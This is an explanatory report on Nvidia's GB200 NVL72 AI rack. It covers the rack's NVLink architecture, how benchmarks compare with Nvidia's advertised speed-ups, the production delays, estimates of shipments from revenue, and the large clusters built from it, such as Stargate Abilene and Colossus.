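# The Nvidia GB200 NVL72: design, delays, training clusters and compute forecasts

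## How the rack works, and what performance tests found

The GB200 NVL72 is a rack-sized computer that Nvidia designed for training and running large AI models. It contains 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic, and 36 central processors (CPUs) that prepare work for them. Nvidia announced it in March 2024 as part of its Blackwell generation of chips. Two successors with the same basic layout have followed, the GB300 NVL72 in 2025 and the Vera Rubin NVL72 in 2026.

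The rack's main novelty is its wiring. A large model does not fit in one GPU's memory, and one GPU would take far too long to train it, so engineers spread the model and its data over thousands. These GPUs swap intermediate results many times in every training step, and a GPU waiting for data sits idle. In Nvidia's machines, a fast, short-range connection called NVLink joins the GPUs within a group, known as an NVLink domain, and a slower cluster network (InfiniBand or Ethernet) joins the groups. Before the GB200, according to Nvidia's documentation, a domain could hold at most eight GPUs on one server board, each with 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth. The new rack puts 72 GPUs in one domain and doubles the bandwidth to 1.8 terabytes per second each.

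The same documentation lists NVLink as 36 times as fast as 400-gigabit Ethernet, but that figure counts traffic in both directions for NVLink and only one for Ethernet. In each direction, a GPU can transfer 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink inside the rack and 50 over Ethernet outside it, so NVLink is 18 times as fast.

### From the die to the rack

Each Blackwell GPU contains two silicon dies, each as large as the chip-printing process allows, connected by a link that carries 10 terabytes per second. Two of these GPUs and one Grace CPU make up a GB200 superchip. Each compute tray holds two superchips, so the rack's 18 compute trays hold 72 GPUs.

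*GB200 Hardware Architecture*, a study by Patel, Chu and Tseng (2024) for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the rest of the rack. Nine further trays hold two NVLink switch chips each. Every GPU has 18 NVLink ports, one for each switch chip, an arrangement that *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) describes for the GB300 version of the rack. Data therefore pass through a single switch chip between any two GPUs, and the whole NVLink network carries 130 terabytes per second.

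The links are copper. One pair of wires carries 200 gigabits per second in one direction, so each GPU needs 36 pairs to send 900 gigabytes per second and 36 more to receive as much, and 72 GPUs need 5,184 cables. Patel and colleagues calculated that optical links would require 648 transceivers per rack, drawing about 19 kilowatts and costing about $550,000 before Nvidia's margin. Copper is cheaper, cooler and more reliable, but it only works over short distances, so the 72 GPUs have to sit close together.

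The rack is liquid-cooled because its GPUs are packed so densely. Air-cooled racks of H100s, the previous generation's standard GPU, typically draw at most about 40 kilowatts. Patel and colleagues estimated about 120 kilowatts for the GB200 NVL72, or 123.6 with the losses from converting the building's current. A later data sheet, SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, lists 1.87 kilowatts per GPU including the CPUs, network cards and a share of the cooling, or about 135 for the rack. The estimates differ mainly in what they include. Few data centres in 2024 could supply or cool that much in one rack, and Nvidia also offered a version spread over two racks of 36 GPUs each.

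The GPUs' fast memory adds up to 13.4 terabytes, or 186 gigabytes each, against 80 on an H100.

One rack contains 144 dies, 72 GPUs and 36 superchips, and confusing these units can double or halve an estimate of a cluster's size. For example, "100,000 GB200" could mean 100,000 GPUs (about 1,400 racks) or 100,000 superchips (about 2,800 racks).

### What the advertised speeds mean

Nvidia advertises the rack at 1,440 petaFLOP/s. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a petaFLOP/s is a million billion of them per second. Nvidia gets this high a figure by using FP4, a four-bit number format that trades precision for speed, and by quoting a "sparse" rating, which assumes that half the entries in a matrix are zero and that the chip can skip them. Ordinary training uses dense matrices and mostly 8-bit (FP8) or 16-bit (BF16) numbers.

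Nvidia's table gives both dense and sparse figures for FP4, but only sparse figures for the other formats. Halving those gives the dense figures for the rack. Dividing the dense figures by 72 gives the speed of one GPU, and the results match the dense ratings in SemiAnalysis's data sheet. The H100 figures below come from DataCrunch's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 for AI Training and Inference*, a cloud vendor's summary.

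| Format | Rack, as advertised (petaFLOP/s) | Rack, dense | One GPU, dense | One H100, dense | Ratio per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 1,440 | 720 | 10 | no FP4 mode | – |
| FP8 | 720 | 360 | 5 | 1.98 | 2.5 |
| BF16 | 360 | 180 | 2.5 | 0.99 | 2.5 |

Analysts often express computing capacity in H100-equivalents. By peak 8-bit speed, one GB200 GPU equals about 2.5 H100s and one rack about 180. The rack's dense BF16 speed is also about 180 petaFLOP/s, because an H100 delivers roughly one petaFLOP/s in that format. Sparse ratings, which are double the dense ones, are widely quoted. Raffi and colleagues, for example, give 360 petaFLOP/s of BF16 for the GB300 rack without noting that this is the sparse rating.

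### Which models gain from a 72-GPU domain

Mixture-of-experts models gain the most. They consist largely of many small sub-networks ("experts"), and only a few of these process each piece of text. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model that has become the standard test case, has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). This reduces arithmetic but adds traffic between GPUs, because each layer has 256 experts spread over many GPUs, and every token has to go to eight of those experts and the results have to come back.

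Suppose a GPU holds 4,096 tokens, each a list of 7,168 two-byte numbers, and the experts are spread over 64 GPUs. In that exchange, the GPU sends each token to eight experts, nearly all of them on other GPUs, for a total of about 460 megabytes. This takes half a millisecond at NVLink's peak one-way rate, but would take nine milliseconds if all the data had to cross a 400-gigabit network card. The results are then sent back, and the backward half of the training step repeats both transfers. All this happens at every expert layer.

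Nvidia's engineers describe tuning this case in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on the company's training software. On H100s, a 64-way split of the experts spans eight servers, and with standard software the exchange would have taken nearly half of each training step. The engineers could hide much of the delay by computing and communicating at the same time, but that required extra memory for buffers, which H100s are short of. On the GB200, the 64 GPUs fit inside one rack, which eliminated the problem. The next bottleneck was the CPUs, which could not issue instructions fast enough to keep the GPUs busy.

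A frontier training run needs far more than one rack, and the rack's advantage shrinks at that scale. Usually, each rack or small group of racks gets its own copy of the model and its own share of the data, and the copies' corrections are combined at each step. This traffic is lighter than the traffic within a copy and can overlap with computation, but it still crosses the cluster network, as it did between eight-GPU servers. Early GB200 racks used the same network cards as most H100 servers. A bigger NVLink domain therefore mainly speeds up exchanges within a copy of the model. If the model outgrows the rack, some of that heavier traffic also has to cross the slower cluster network.

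Nvidia's own figures allow a fairly clean test of the rack design, because Nvidia also sells a Blackwell GPU, the B200, in servers of eight. The GB200's GPU runs at higher power and has a peak about 11% higher (2,500 teraFLOP/s in BF16 against 2,250, per SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*). With the September 2025 software in Nvidia's *Performance* tables, the rack was 10% faster per GPU than the servers on Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model in which every parameter works on every token. The chip's higher peak would explain all of that gain. On DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, the rack was 53% faster. With a finer-grained way of scaling the numbers, its lead on DeepSeek-V3 fell to 31%, and on Llama it was slightly slower than the servers. In training, the larger domain and the rest of the rack design therefore seem to add roughly 20 to 40% to performance on a mixture-of-experts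 model and about nothing on a dense one, at least at 128 to 256 GPUs.

### Nvidia's two headline claims

Nvidia advertises 30 times faster inference (running a finished model for users) and 4 times faster training than the H100. In a footnote to each figure, it describes the performance as "projected".

The training figure assumes a mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 trillion parameters, trained on either 4,096 eight-GPU H100 servers or 456 GB200 racks. Both systems have about 32,800 GPUs, so the figure is a claim about speed per GPU. The chips' peak ratings account for a factor of 2.5, and the remaining factor of 1.6 would have to come from better communication and software.

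The inference figure applies to narrower conditions. Each user sends a prompt of 32,768 tokens, waits up to five seconds for the first token of the answer and then gets another every 50 milliseconds. The H100 servers have to exchange data over InfiniBand, which is when they perform worst, and the Blackwell GPUs can use FP4, which the H100 doesn't support.

Nvidia's *Speed Demon*, a post on the MLPerf Inference benchmark, also gives a figure of "30 times", but for the throughput of a whole 72-GPU rack relative to one server of eight H200s (H100s with more memory). Most of that gain comes from having nine times as many GPUs, and throughput per GPU was a little over three times as high.

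### Serving tests

Independent results on inference range from less than 3 to about 30, and the speed that each user demands explains much of the spread.

The results at the low end come from LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025), a two-part report from the team behind SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. With 2,000-token prompts, each GPU in the rack generated 7,583 tokens per second in June 2025, 2.7 times the H100's rate. By September LMSYS had reached 13,386, or 4.8 times. Some of that increase came from using smaller number formats. With the older formats, the September code generated 9,087 tokens per second, which works out to about 3.3 times the H100's rate.

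SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* shows how the ratio changes with speed. With both chips running in FP8, a million tokens cost $0.082 on the GB200 and $0.59 on the H100 when each user received 54 tokens per second. At 100 tokens per second, they cost $0.11 and $2.18, a ratio of 20. SemiAnalysis counts the GB200's hourly cost as about 1.6 times the H100's, which implies roughly 11 times the throughput per GPU at the lower speed and 31 times at the higher one. An operator that sells fast responses can therefore reach Nvidia's figure of 30 without FP4, but one that serves as many users as possible at low speeds will see a much smaller gain.

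SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* compares the rack with eight-GPU servers that also use Blackwell GPUs, both running in FP4. The rack served up to 4.4 times as many tokens per GPU, with the widest gap at 125 tokens per second per user. Much of the rack's advantage in this test comes from its larger NVLink domain, because fast responses require small batches, which leave little computation to overlap with communication between GPUs.

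### Training tests

MLPerf Training, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a fixed quality. Vendors tune their own entries, and MLCommons verifies them. The GB200 rack first appeared in the June 2025 round. Nvidia reported training Llama 3.1 405B in 121 minutes on 512 Blackwell GPUs, 2.2 times faster than the 269 minutes on 512 GPUs of the previous generation. Fine-tuning a smaller model on eight GPUs was 2.5 times faster. Eight GPUs also fit in an older NVLink domain, so this gain did not come from the 72-GPU domain. It matches the ratio of peak speeds, and the larger memory also helped somewhat.

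The largest Blackwell entry in the June 2025 round used 2,496 GPUs. CoreWeave, the cloud company that ran it with Nvidia and IBM, reported more than twice the speed of the older chips at the same scale. Each copy of the model ran on 64 GPUs in one rack, and 39 copies ran in parallel, so only the traffic between copies left the racks. The other eight GPUs in each rack were not used. Nvidia recommends keeping some GPUs spare in large jobs so that one fault does not take a whole rack out of the run.

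A year later, in June 2026, 8,192 GB200 GPUs in Microsoft's cloud finished the Llama test in 7.07 minutes, as Nvidia and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark* both report. This run used 16 times as many GPUs as the 512-GPU run and finished 17 times as fast. Adding GPUs normally reduces efficiency somewhat, so a year of better software (possibly with lower precision) must have more than made up for the loss. These runs are all too short to reveal much about cooling or cabling faults, which matter a great deal over months.

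*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) puts the price of a rack at about $3.9 million with networking and storage, and its total cost per GPU, including power, at about 1.6 times the H100's. Each GPU therefore has to be at least 1.6 times as fast as an H100 to justify its cost. The twofold speed-up in the MLPerf results exceeds that threshold by a modest margin.

The rack had a somewhat larger lead in the Megatron Core tests of March 2026. On DeepSeek-V3 in FP8, 256 GB200 GPUs each sustained 1,048 teraFLOP/s, 2.8 times the 368 sustained by each of 1,024 H100s, though the smaller cluster may have helped a little. On Qwen3-235B, another mixture-of-experts model, the factor was 2.3, with both systems using BF16 and 256 GPUs. These published results are all below Nvidia's figure of 4 and close to the 2.5 expected from the peak ratings, so the H100-equivalent is a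 serviceable unit for training.

### How much of the gain is software

In 2026 Nvidia announced a record for DeepSeek-V3 of 1,648 teraFLOP/s per GPU on 256 GB300 GPUs, compared with 606 in "earlier GB200 NVL72 results". It described this as about three times the throughput "in a single generation". Other results on the same model show how much of that gain came from the hardware. The last column below gives utilisation, which is each speed divided by the chip's dense peak in the same format.

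| Software | GPU | Format | TeraFLOP/s per GPU | Share of dense peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated | GB200 | not stated | 606 | unknown |
| November 2025 | GB200 | BF16 | 782 | 31% |
| November 2025 | GB200 | FP8 | 1,003 | 20% |
| March 2026 | H100 | FP8 | 368 | 19% |
| March 2026 | GB200 | BF16 | 857 | 34% |
| March 2026 | GB200 | FP8 | 1,048 | 21% |
| August 2026 | GB200 | FP8 | 1,276 | 26% |
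| August 2026 | GB300 | FP8 | 1,635 | 33% |

The August 2026 rows come from a newer edition of Nvidia's *Performance* tables, and the GB300's percentage assumes the same 8-bit peak as the GB200's. With software of the same date and the same number format, the GB300 is 1.28 times faster than the GB200. Since 1,648 is 2.7 times 606, the remaining factor of about 2.1 comes from better software and any difference in format. The 606 can't be converted to a utilisation because Nvidia does not give its format. It would be 24% of the peak in BF16 and 12% in FP8.

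Measured utilisation is lower in FP8 than in BF16, even though training runs faster, because the chip's peak speed doubles while parts of the calculation have traditionally stayed in 16-bit. Patel and Nishball found 54% in BF16 and 43% in FP8 for Llama 3 405B on an H100 cluster that Nvidia ran. Mixture-of-experts models also have much lower utilisation than dense ones. Anyone who estimates a training run from a count of chips has to assume a utilisation figure, and the choice can change the answer by a factor of two.

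New chips usually run slowly at first. The H100's BF16 utilisation on one standard test rose from 34% to 54% during 2024, on unchanged hardware. The rack needed more software rewritten than most, because it behaves differently from a cluster of small servers. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (Sul, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford and the coding-tool company Cursor, found that a naive baseline was faster than every specialised mixture-of-experts system tested on these racks in nearly half of the configurations. The specialised code was designed for a slow network and relied on the CPU, and the rack's CPUs ran some common operations up to three times slower than those in conventional servers. The study's replacement system raised throughput by 41% in a production run on 512 GB300 GPUs.

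*Zero-SM NCCL* (He, Shen and colleagues, November 2026) reported smaller gains from changing how GPUs handle communication. Communication normally uses some of the GPU's computing units, which slows whatever else is running. Moving that work to dedicated copying hardware sped up training by up to 3.5% under one way of splitting a model and up to 15% under another, but performance got worse with small messages.

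### Where Vera Rubin stands

The MLPerf Training round of 16 November 2026 was the first to include Vera Rubin. Nvidia (2026) reported that it ran at 1.4 to 2 times the GB300's speed per GPU, depending on the test, and had the fastest time on six of the seven tests. A cluster of 10,240 GB300 GPUs was fastest on the seventh, DeepSeek-V3, because of its size; with 1,024 GPUs each, Vera Rubin was twice as fast. Multiplying that by the 1.28 above would make a Rubin GPU about 2.5 times as fast as a GB200 GPU on this model, but this is only a rough estimate because the two ratios come from different tests.

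The published gains for inference are larger and need more careful interpretation. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) examines a CoreWeave chart in which Vera Rubin produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 running 2025 software. Compared with a GB300 running July 2026 software, Vera Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt when each user received up to 100 tokens per second, and about four times as many near 200. The Vera Rubin figures came from a pre-production rack, and its software has had little time to improve.

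## Delays and production, from supply-chain reports and company accounts

Nvidia announced the GB200 NVL72 in March 2024 and hoped to ship it the same year, but its Taiwanese suppliers did not begin shipping racks until the end of March 2025. A flaw in the Blackwell chip limited the supply of working GPUs in 2024, and faults in the rack, such as overheating and leaking coolant, then held up assembly into the spring of 2025.

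### The flaw in the chip

Quartz reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in spring 2024 that Blackwell would start shipping in the company's second quarter, which ended in July. Nvidia sent customers only samples in that quarter. In early August The Information, a technology news site, reported a design flaw, and on 28 August Nvidia acknowledged a production problem. Fierce Sensors quotes Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, as writing that the company had "executed a change to the Blackwell GPU mask to improve production yield". The mask is the stencil through which light prints a circuit onto silicon, and the yield is the share of chips that work.

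Kress expected production to ramp up in the fiscal quarter that began in late October 2024. Fortune (2024) noted that this still narrowly met Nvidia's plan to begin shipping in the second half of the year. The trade outlet DCD puts the delay at three months.

Kress did not identify the fault in her statement, but Patel, Chu and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked*, linked it to a new way of joining the GPU's two dies. TSMC, which manufactures the chip, had previously mounted the dies of large AI chips on a single slab of silicon. Thin silicon is brittle, and these slabs had reached their practical size limit. For Blackwell, TSMC switched to CoWoS-L, a method no high-volume chip had used before. In CoWoS-L, an organic base holds small silicon bridges that carry signals between the dies.

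The new package was hard to make. The dies, bridges and base expand by different amounts when they heat up, which can warp the package. The bridges also need very precise placement, because they carry all the traffic between the two dies. Patel and colleagues reported a rumour that Nvidia had to redesign the bridges and the top wiring layers of the die, and they considered this a main cause of the delay. New wiring layers would require a new mask without changing what the chip does, so the rumour is consistent with Kress's statement and with Huang's remark in August that "there were no functional changes necessary".

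TSMC also had too little CoWoS-L capacity for Nvidia's goal of over a million chips a quarter, so it was building a new plant and converting older lines. Nvidia reserved most of the chips it could get for GB200 racks. Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to all but cancel its eight-GPU Blackwell servers, but Nvidia went on to sell them.

By December 2024 the chip was no longer the main obstacle. TrendForce's *GB200 Rack Supply Chain Requires Further Optimization* (2024) found GPU production largely on plan, although shipments in the last quarter of 2024 were small. It still moved the expected peak in rack shipments to the second and third quarters of 2025, later than previously forecast, because suppliers of other rack components needed more time.

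### The faults in the rack

Patel and colleagues had already listed problems with the rack in August 2024, including overheating, trouble with power delivery, and water leaking from the cooling system's quick-release couplings. They considered most of these minor at the time and blamed the chip for the delay.

In November 2024 The Information reported that GPUs were overheating when 72 of them ran together in a rack, which made the servers slower and less reliable. The smaller 36-GPU rack had similar trouble, and Nvidia had asked its suppliers for several design changes. According to DCD's summary, the report relied on unnamed Nvidia employees and customers. Nvidia declined to say whether the rack design was final. A spokesperson said that "engineering iterations are normal and expected" and that fitting such systems into different data centres required working with customers.

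In the same month, Michael Dell, the founder of the computer maker Dell, said the company was already delivering GB200 racks to CoreWeave, but he did not say how many.

The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that suppliers had largely solved the problems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*. At a trade show that month, Nvidia's Taiwanese partners said rack shipments had begun at the end of the first quarter and they were expanding capacity quickly. Unnamed engineers told the newspaper they had spent months on overheating and leaks. They also described software bugs and faulty connections between chips, which they attributed to the difficulty of synchronising so many processors. One engineer said internal tests had revealed connection problems only two or three months earlier.

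Almost all the details of these faults come from unnamed people, but separate accounts over nine months agree on the overheating and the leaks, and Nvidia later confirmed the general picture. In the *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* in May 2025 (Nvidia's fiscal years end in January), Kress called the racks "complex to build" and reported a significant improvement in manufacturing yields.

### Estimating the number of GPUs from revenue

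Nvidia reports revenue every quarter but rarely says how many chips it has sold. Blackwell products brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025, about a third of data-centre revenue. In the next quarter they accounted for nearly 70% of data-centre compute revenue, which excludes most networking equipment.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing capacity, uses such figures to estimate the number of GPUs shipped. It starts with Nvidia's compute revenue for each quarter and subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services. It then splits the rest among chip models, relying mostly on Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated price per GPU.

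Estimates of the rack's price vary by about a third. HSBC analysts put a GB200 NVL72 at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. SemiAnalysis puts it at $3.2 to $3.5 million, depending on whether the buyer is one of the largest cloud companies or a smaller provider. Epoch AI uses a lower range than SemiAnalysis, $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU, because Nvidia books part of the rack's price as networking revenue and other companies supply some of the parts.

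With this method, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, excluding China. Of these, 1.6 million were the original type and 940,000 were the newer B300. If every GPU of the original type had gone into a 72-GPU rack, they would have filled about 22,000 GB200 racks. The true number is lower because some went into eight-GPU servers.

Huang gave a higher total for the same period. He said 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but he was counting dies, two per GPU, so his figure means 3 million GPUs. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.54 million is about 15% lower. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because 2.54 million GPUs would contain only about 5 million dies.

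Epoch AI suggests it may have assigned too much revenue to the previous generation, Hopper. It estimates 4.3 million Hopper GPUs, while Huang's figure is 4 million. At Epoch AI's prices, the extra 300,000 Hoppers would account for about $8 billion, enough to buy some 200,000 Blackwell GPUs and close a little under half of the gap.

Its Blackwell prices could also be too high. The estimate implies total Blackwell revenue of about $100 billion, or about $33,000 per GPU across 3 million GPUs, which is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the GB200. A larger share of cheaper products, such as GPUs for eight-GPU servers, would lower the average. Huang's figure comes directly from the company and is probably the better guide to the total, but Epoch AI's method also breaks the total down by model and can be updated every quarter.

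### How many racks a week

According to the transcript of Nvidia's May 2025 call, Kress gave a much larger figure, saying that major hyperscalers were on average "each deploying nearly 1,000" NVL72 racks, or 72,000 GPUs, per week. DIGITIMES and CIO Dive reported the same figure without the word "each", and CIO Dive presented it as the average for large cloud providers during the quarter.

The figure of 72,000 GPUs a week can only be right as a combined total. If two companies had each installed GPUs at that rate from late April to the end of October 2025, they would have installed 3.7 million, more than Nvidia had shipped to all its customers by then. Kress said on the same call that Microsoft had deployed "tens of thousands" of Blackwell GPUs so far, which would have taken about a week at 72,000 a week.

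A combined rate of 72,000 GPUs a week fits the other evidence well. Epoch AI's revenue shares and prices imply that Nvidia had sold somewhat under a million Blackwell GPUs by the end of April 2025. Another 26 weeks at that rate would add 1.9 million, bringing the total to about 2.8 million by the end of October, close to Huang's figure of 3 million.

A year later, Nvidia said in its *NVDA Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that hyperscalers and leading model developers had each deployed "hundreds and thousands" of Blackwell GPUs in total, presumably meaning hundreds of thousands. At 72,000 a week, each hyperscaler would have deployed about 3.7 million in that year alone.

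### From a sale to a running rack

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts chips that companies have sold or delivered, some of which may not be in use yet. Manufacturers such as Dell and Foxconn assemble many of the racks, so Nvidia can record a sale before the rack is finished. The customer then needs one of the few data centres that can power and cool it.

The gap between GPU sales and rack shipments was probably widest at the start. At Epoch AI's prices, the $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the quarter to January 2025 would have paid for roughly 300,000 GPUs, enough for about 4,000 racks. But the Taiwanese suppliers did not begin shipping racks until the end of March, so many of those GPUs must have gone into smaller servers or been waiting for assembly. One analyst told the Financial Times that Nvidia had given its suppliers too little time to prepare, and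 expected the risk from unsold GB200 stock to ease in the second half of 2025.

Installation later became faster. In November 2025, Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) said its partners had "mastered the build-to-installation process". A year later, Kerravala (2026) wrote in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that hyperscalers had put Vera Rubin racks into production in about a month, half the time needed for the Grace Blackwell generation. This implies a lag of about two months for the GB200 and GB300. At 72,000 GPUs a week, that lag would leave about 600,000 GPUs delivered but not yet working. Estimates of computing capacity in use in late 2025 should therefore be well below cumulative sales, perhaps by a fifth.

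Even an installed rack does not always provide 72 working GPUs. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia recommended in 2024 keeping at least one four-GPU tray per rack in reserve, or nearly 6% of the rack's GPUs. This advice predates volume shipments, so it shows what Nvidia expected, not how often racks have failed in service. There is much less public evidence on failure rates than on production.

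The GB200 is also awkward to repair because technicians can't replace individual GPUs on its main circuit board. Nvidia planned a new board for the GB300 that would have allowed this, but Tom's Hardware, again citing the Financial Times, reported that Nvidia went back to the GB200's board after two suppliers had trouble installing the new one. That made the GB300 easier to produce on time but harder to maintain.

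### The GB300 and Vera Rubin take over

The GB200 was Nvidia's main product for only about half a year after the Taiwanese suppliers began shipping racks. The GB300 entered production in mid-2025. Nvidia said it overtook the GB200 in the quarter to October, with about two-thirds of all Blackwell revenue, and called the transition "seamless". Reusing the same rack format and circuit board probably helped, since suppliers had already worked through the GB200's faults. The newer rack costs somewhat more. HSBC put its price at $3 million, and Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million per rack.

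Nvidia said in November 2025 that Vera Rubin would ramp up in the second half of 2026, and it kept to that schedule. Nvidia confirmed in its results of 17 November 2026 that the new rack had shipped. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), a little under a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter. By comparison, Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025.

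Vera Rubin racks were by then running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, according to *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026). Nvidia did not disclose how many it had shipped or their average price, so outside estimates of shipments will again depend on an assumed price.

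## The clusters built from it and the models trained on them

Based on Epoch AI's estimates, four large American data centres held roughly 400,000 GPUs in GB200 racks by the end of 2025. That is about a quarter of the original Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia had sold by October. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, is the earliest OpenAI model with a documented link between its training and the GB200 NVL72.

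### How outsiders estimate what a site contains

Companies seldom publish the number of chips in a data centre, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Data centers*, a public dataset of about 100 sites, draws on satellite images, permits and company statements. SemiAnalysis has a similar model but sells access to it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

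Epoch AI's *Methodology* relies heavily on cooling equipment to estimate how many chips a data centre holds. AI chips turn electricity into heat, and most AI data centres have large cooling units on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI counts the units and the fans on each, estimates how much heat they can remove, and works out how much power the computing equipment can draw. It then divides this "IT power" by the power needed per chip, including the chip's share of CPUs, networking and other equipment, which is about 2 kilowatts for a GPU in a GB200 rack. Permits for backup generators and gas turbines provide a second estimate of the power, and occasionally a company discloses its chip count.

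In principle, the true cooling capacity could be half or double the model's estimate. Where Epoch AI had other figures for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of them, but Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same data. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The type of chip and the date a building starts operating are also uncertain. If the chip type is undisclosed, Epoch AI assumes that a site contains whatever its owner was buying about three months earlier. To estimate the start date, it looks for signs such as finished cooling equipment and fewer construction vehicles. These judgements can be far off. In mid-2026, Epoch AI put the capacity of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio at 760,000 H100-equivalents as of late May, the largest in the dataset. By October, Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* gave only 419,000 for May.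 Infrared drone footage from late August showed heat coming from some of the site's buildings but not others.

The dataset covers only about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79%. A site may contain more than one cluster, because Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings with the same owner or operator as one data centre even if no network joins them. Satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are training a model or serving users.

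### Abilene and the "64,000 GB200"

The best-documented GB200 site is in Abilene, Texas. It is the first data centre of Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure programme. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the site at 127,000 H100-equivalents in late September 2025, with one building running, and 255,000 in late December, with two. One GB200 GPU equals about 2.5 H100s, so these figures correspond to about 50,000 and 100,000 GB200 GPUs, or 700 and 1,400 racks. Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) reports that journalists who toured the half-built complex in September walked through halls containing tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs, which is consistent with Epoch AI's figure.

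Dividing by 2.5 reverses Epoch AI's conversion, so it confirms the unit but not the number of chips. Power is a better check. Oracle told investors in September 2026 that six of the eight buildings provided 618 megawatts, an average of 103 each. If a building holds 50,000 GPUs, each gets about 2 kilowatts, close to the 1.87 in SemiAnalysis's data sheet. If it held 50,000 superchips, each GPU would get only about 1 kilowatt, roughly half of what it needs.

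Before the racks arrived, reports gave a much smaller number. OODA Loop's *Stargate to Require 64,000 Nvidia GPUs by 2026* cited an anonymous source who said the site would house 64,000 GB200s by the end of 2026, with the first 16,000 in place by summer 2025. The headline of Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene* also called them GPUs. If the 64,000 were individual GPUs, the finished site would have had about 160,000 H100-equivalents, an odd size for OpenAI's flagship when xAI's Colossus 1 already had more in February 2025.

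If the source meant superchips, the plan was for 128,000 GPUs. This meaning is more likely, because that number is much closer to the roughly 100,000 GPUs in the first two buildings. Either way, the plan was for far fewer GPUs than the site's eventual total, because Oracle filled the other six buildings with a newer chip. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists 302,400 B300s, the GPUs used in the GB300 rack, at Abilene by November 2026. With the GB200s, the total is about 400,000 GPUs.

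There is no reliable rule for reading such reports. Epoch AI has found that "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" in industry sources usually means 50,000 GPUs, the opposite of what seems to have happened here. When a report also gives the power, dividing it by the number of chips normally shows which unit was counted.

The opening dates of the later buildings are less certain than their contents. Epoch AI estimates that the third and fourth began operating in late May 2026. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026), which also uses satellite images and permits, reported that they were still not online in June, three months after the date in the permits.

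### Fairwater Atlanta, Colossus and Prometheus

Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta was bigger than Abilene in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts it at 388,000 H100-equivalents from October 2025, or about 150,000 Blackwell GPUs, and at about twice that from June 2026. It lists OpenAI and Microsoft as likely users. Microsoft has disclosed that the site contains GB200s, but w.media's *Microsoft launches "planet-scale AI superfactory" in Atlanta* (2025) describes the Fairwater design as using both GB200 and GB300 GPUs. Epoch AI counts the two as equal in 8-bit speed, so the mix barely affects the site's capacity, but the number of GB200 racks is uncertain. Microsoft says in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that it designed these sites for pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of data) and for later stages such as reinforcement learning, which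 rewards a model for good answers.

xAI, now part of SpaceX, built two sites in Memphis, Tennessee, and the GB200 had a very different role in each. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, the first site had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s by February 2025, and xAI added 30,000 GPUs in GB200 racks only in July. Those made up about 13% of the chips and a little over a quarter of the computing capacity.

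xAI's Colossus 2 began with GB200s. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes SpaceX's S-1, the filing a company makes before it sells shares to the public, which lists the first cluster at "approximately 110,000 GB200 processors" and 210 megawatts. That is 1.9 kilowatts per processor, so "processors" here means GPUs. Epoch AI dates this cluster to October 2025. xAI then moved to the GB200's successor, the GB300, with 110,000 GPUs by April 2026 and, Epoch AI estimates, another 220,000 by June.

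Companies sometimes train models at sites they don't own. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, and it also uses part of Colossus 2.

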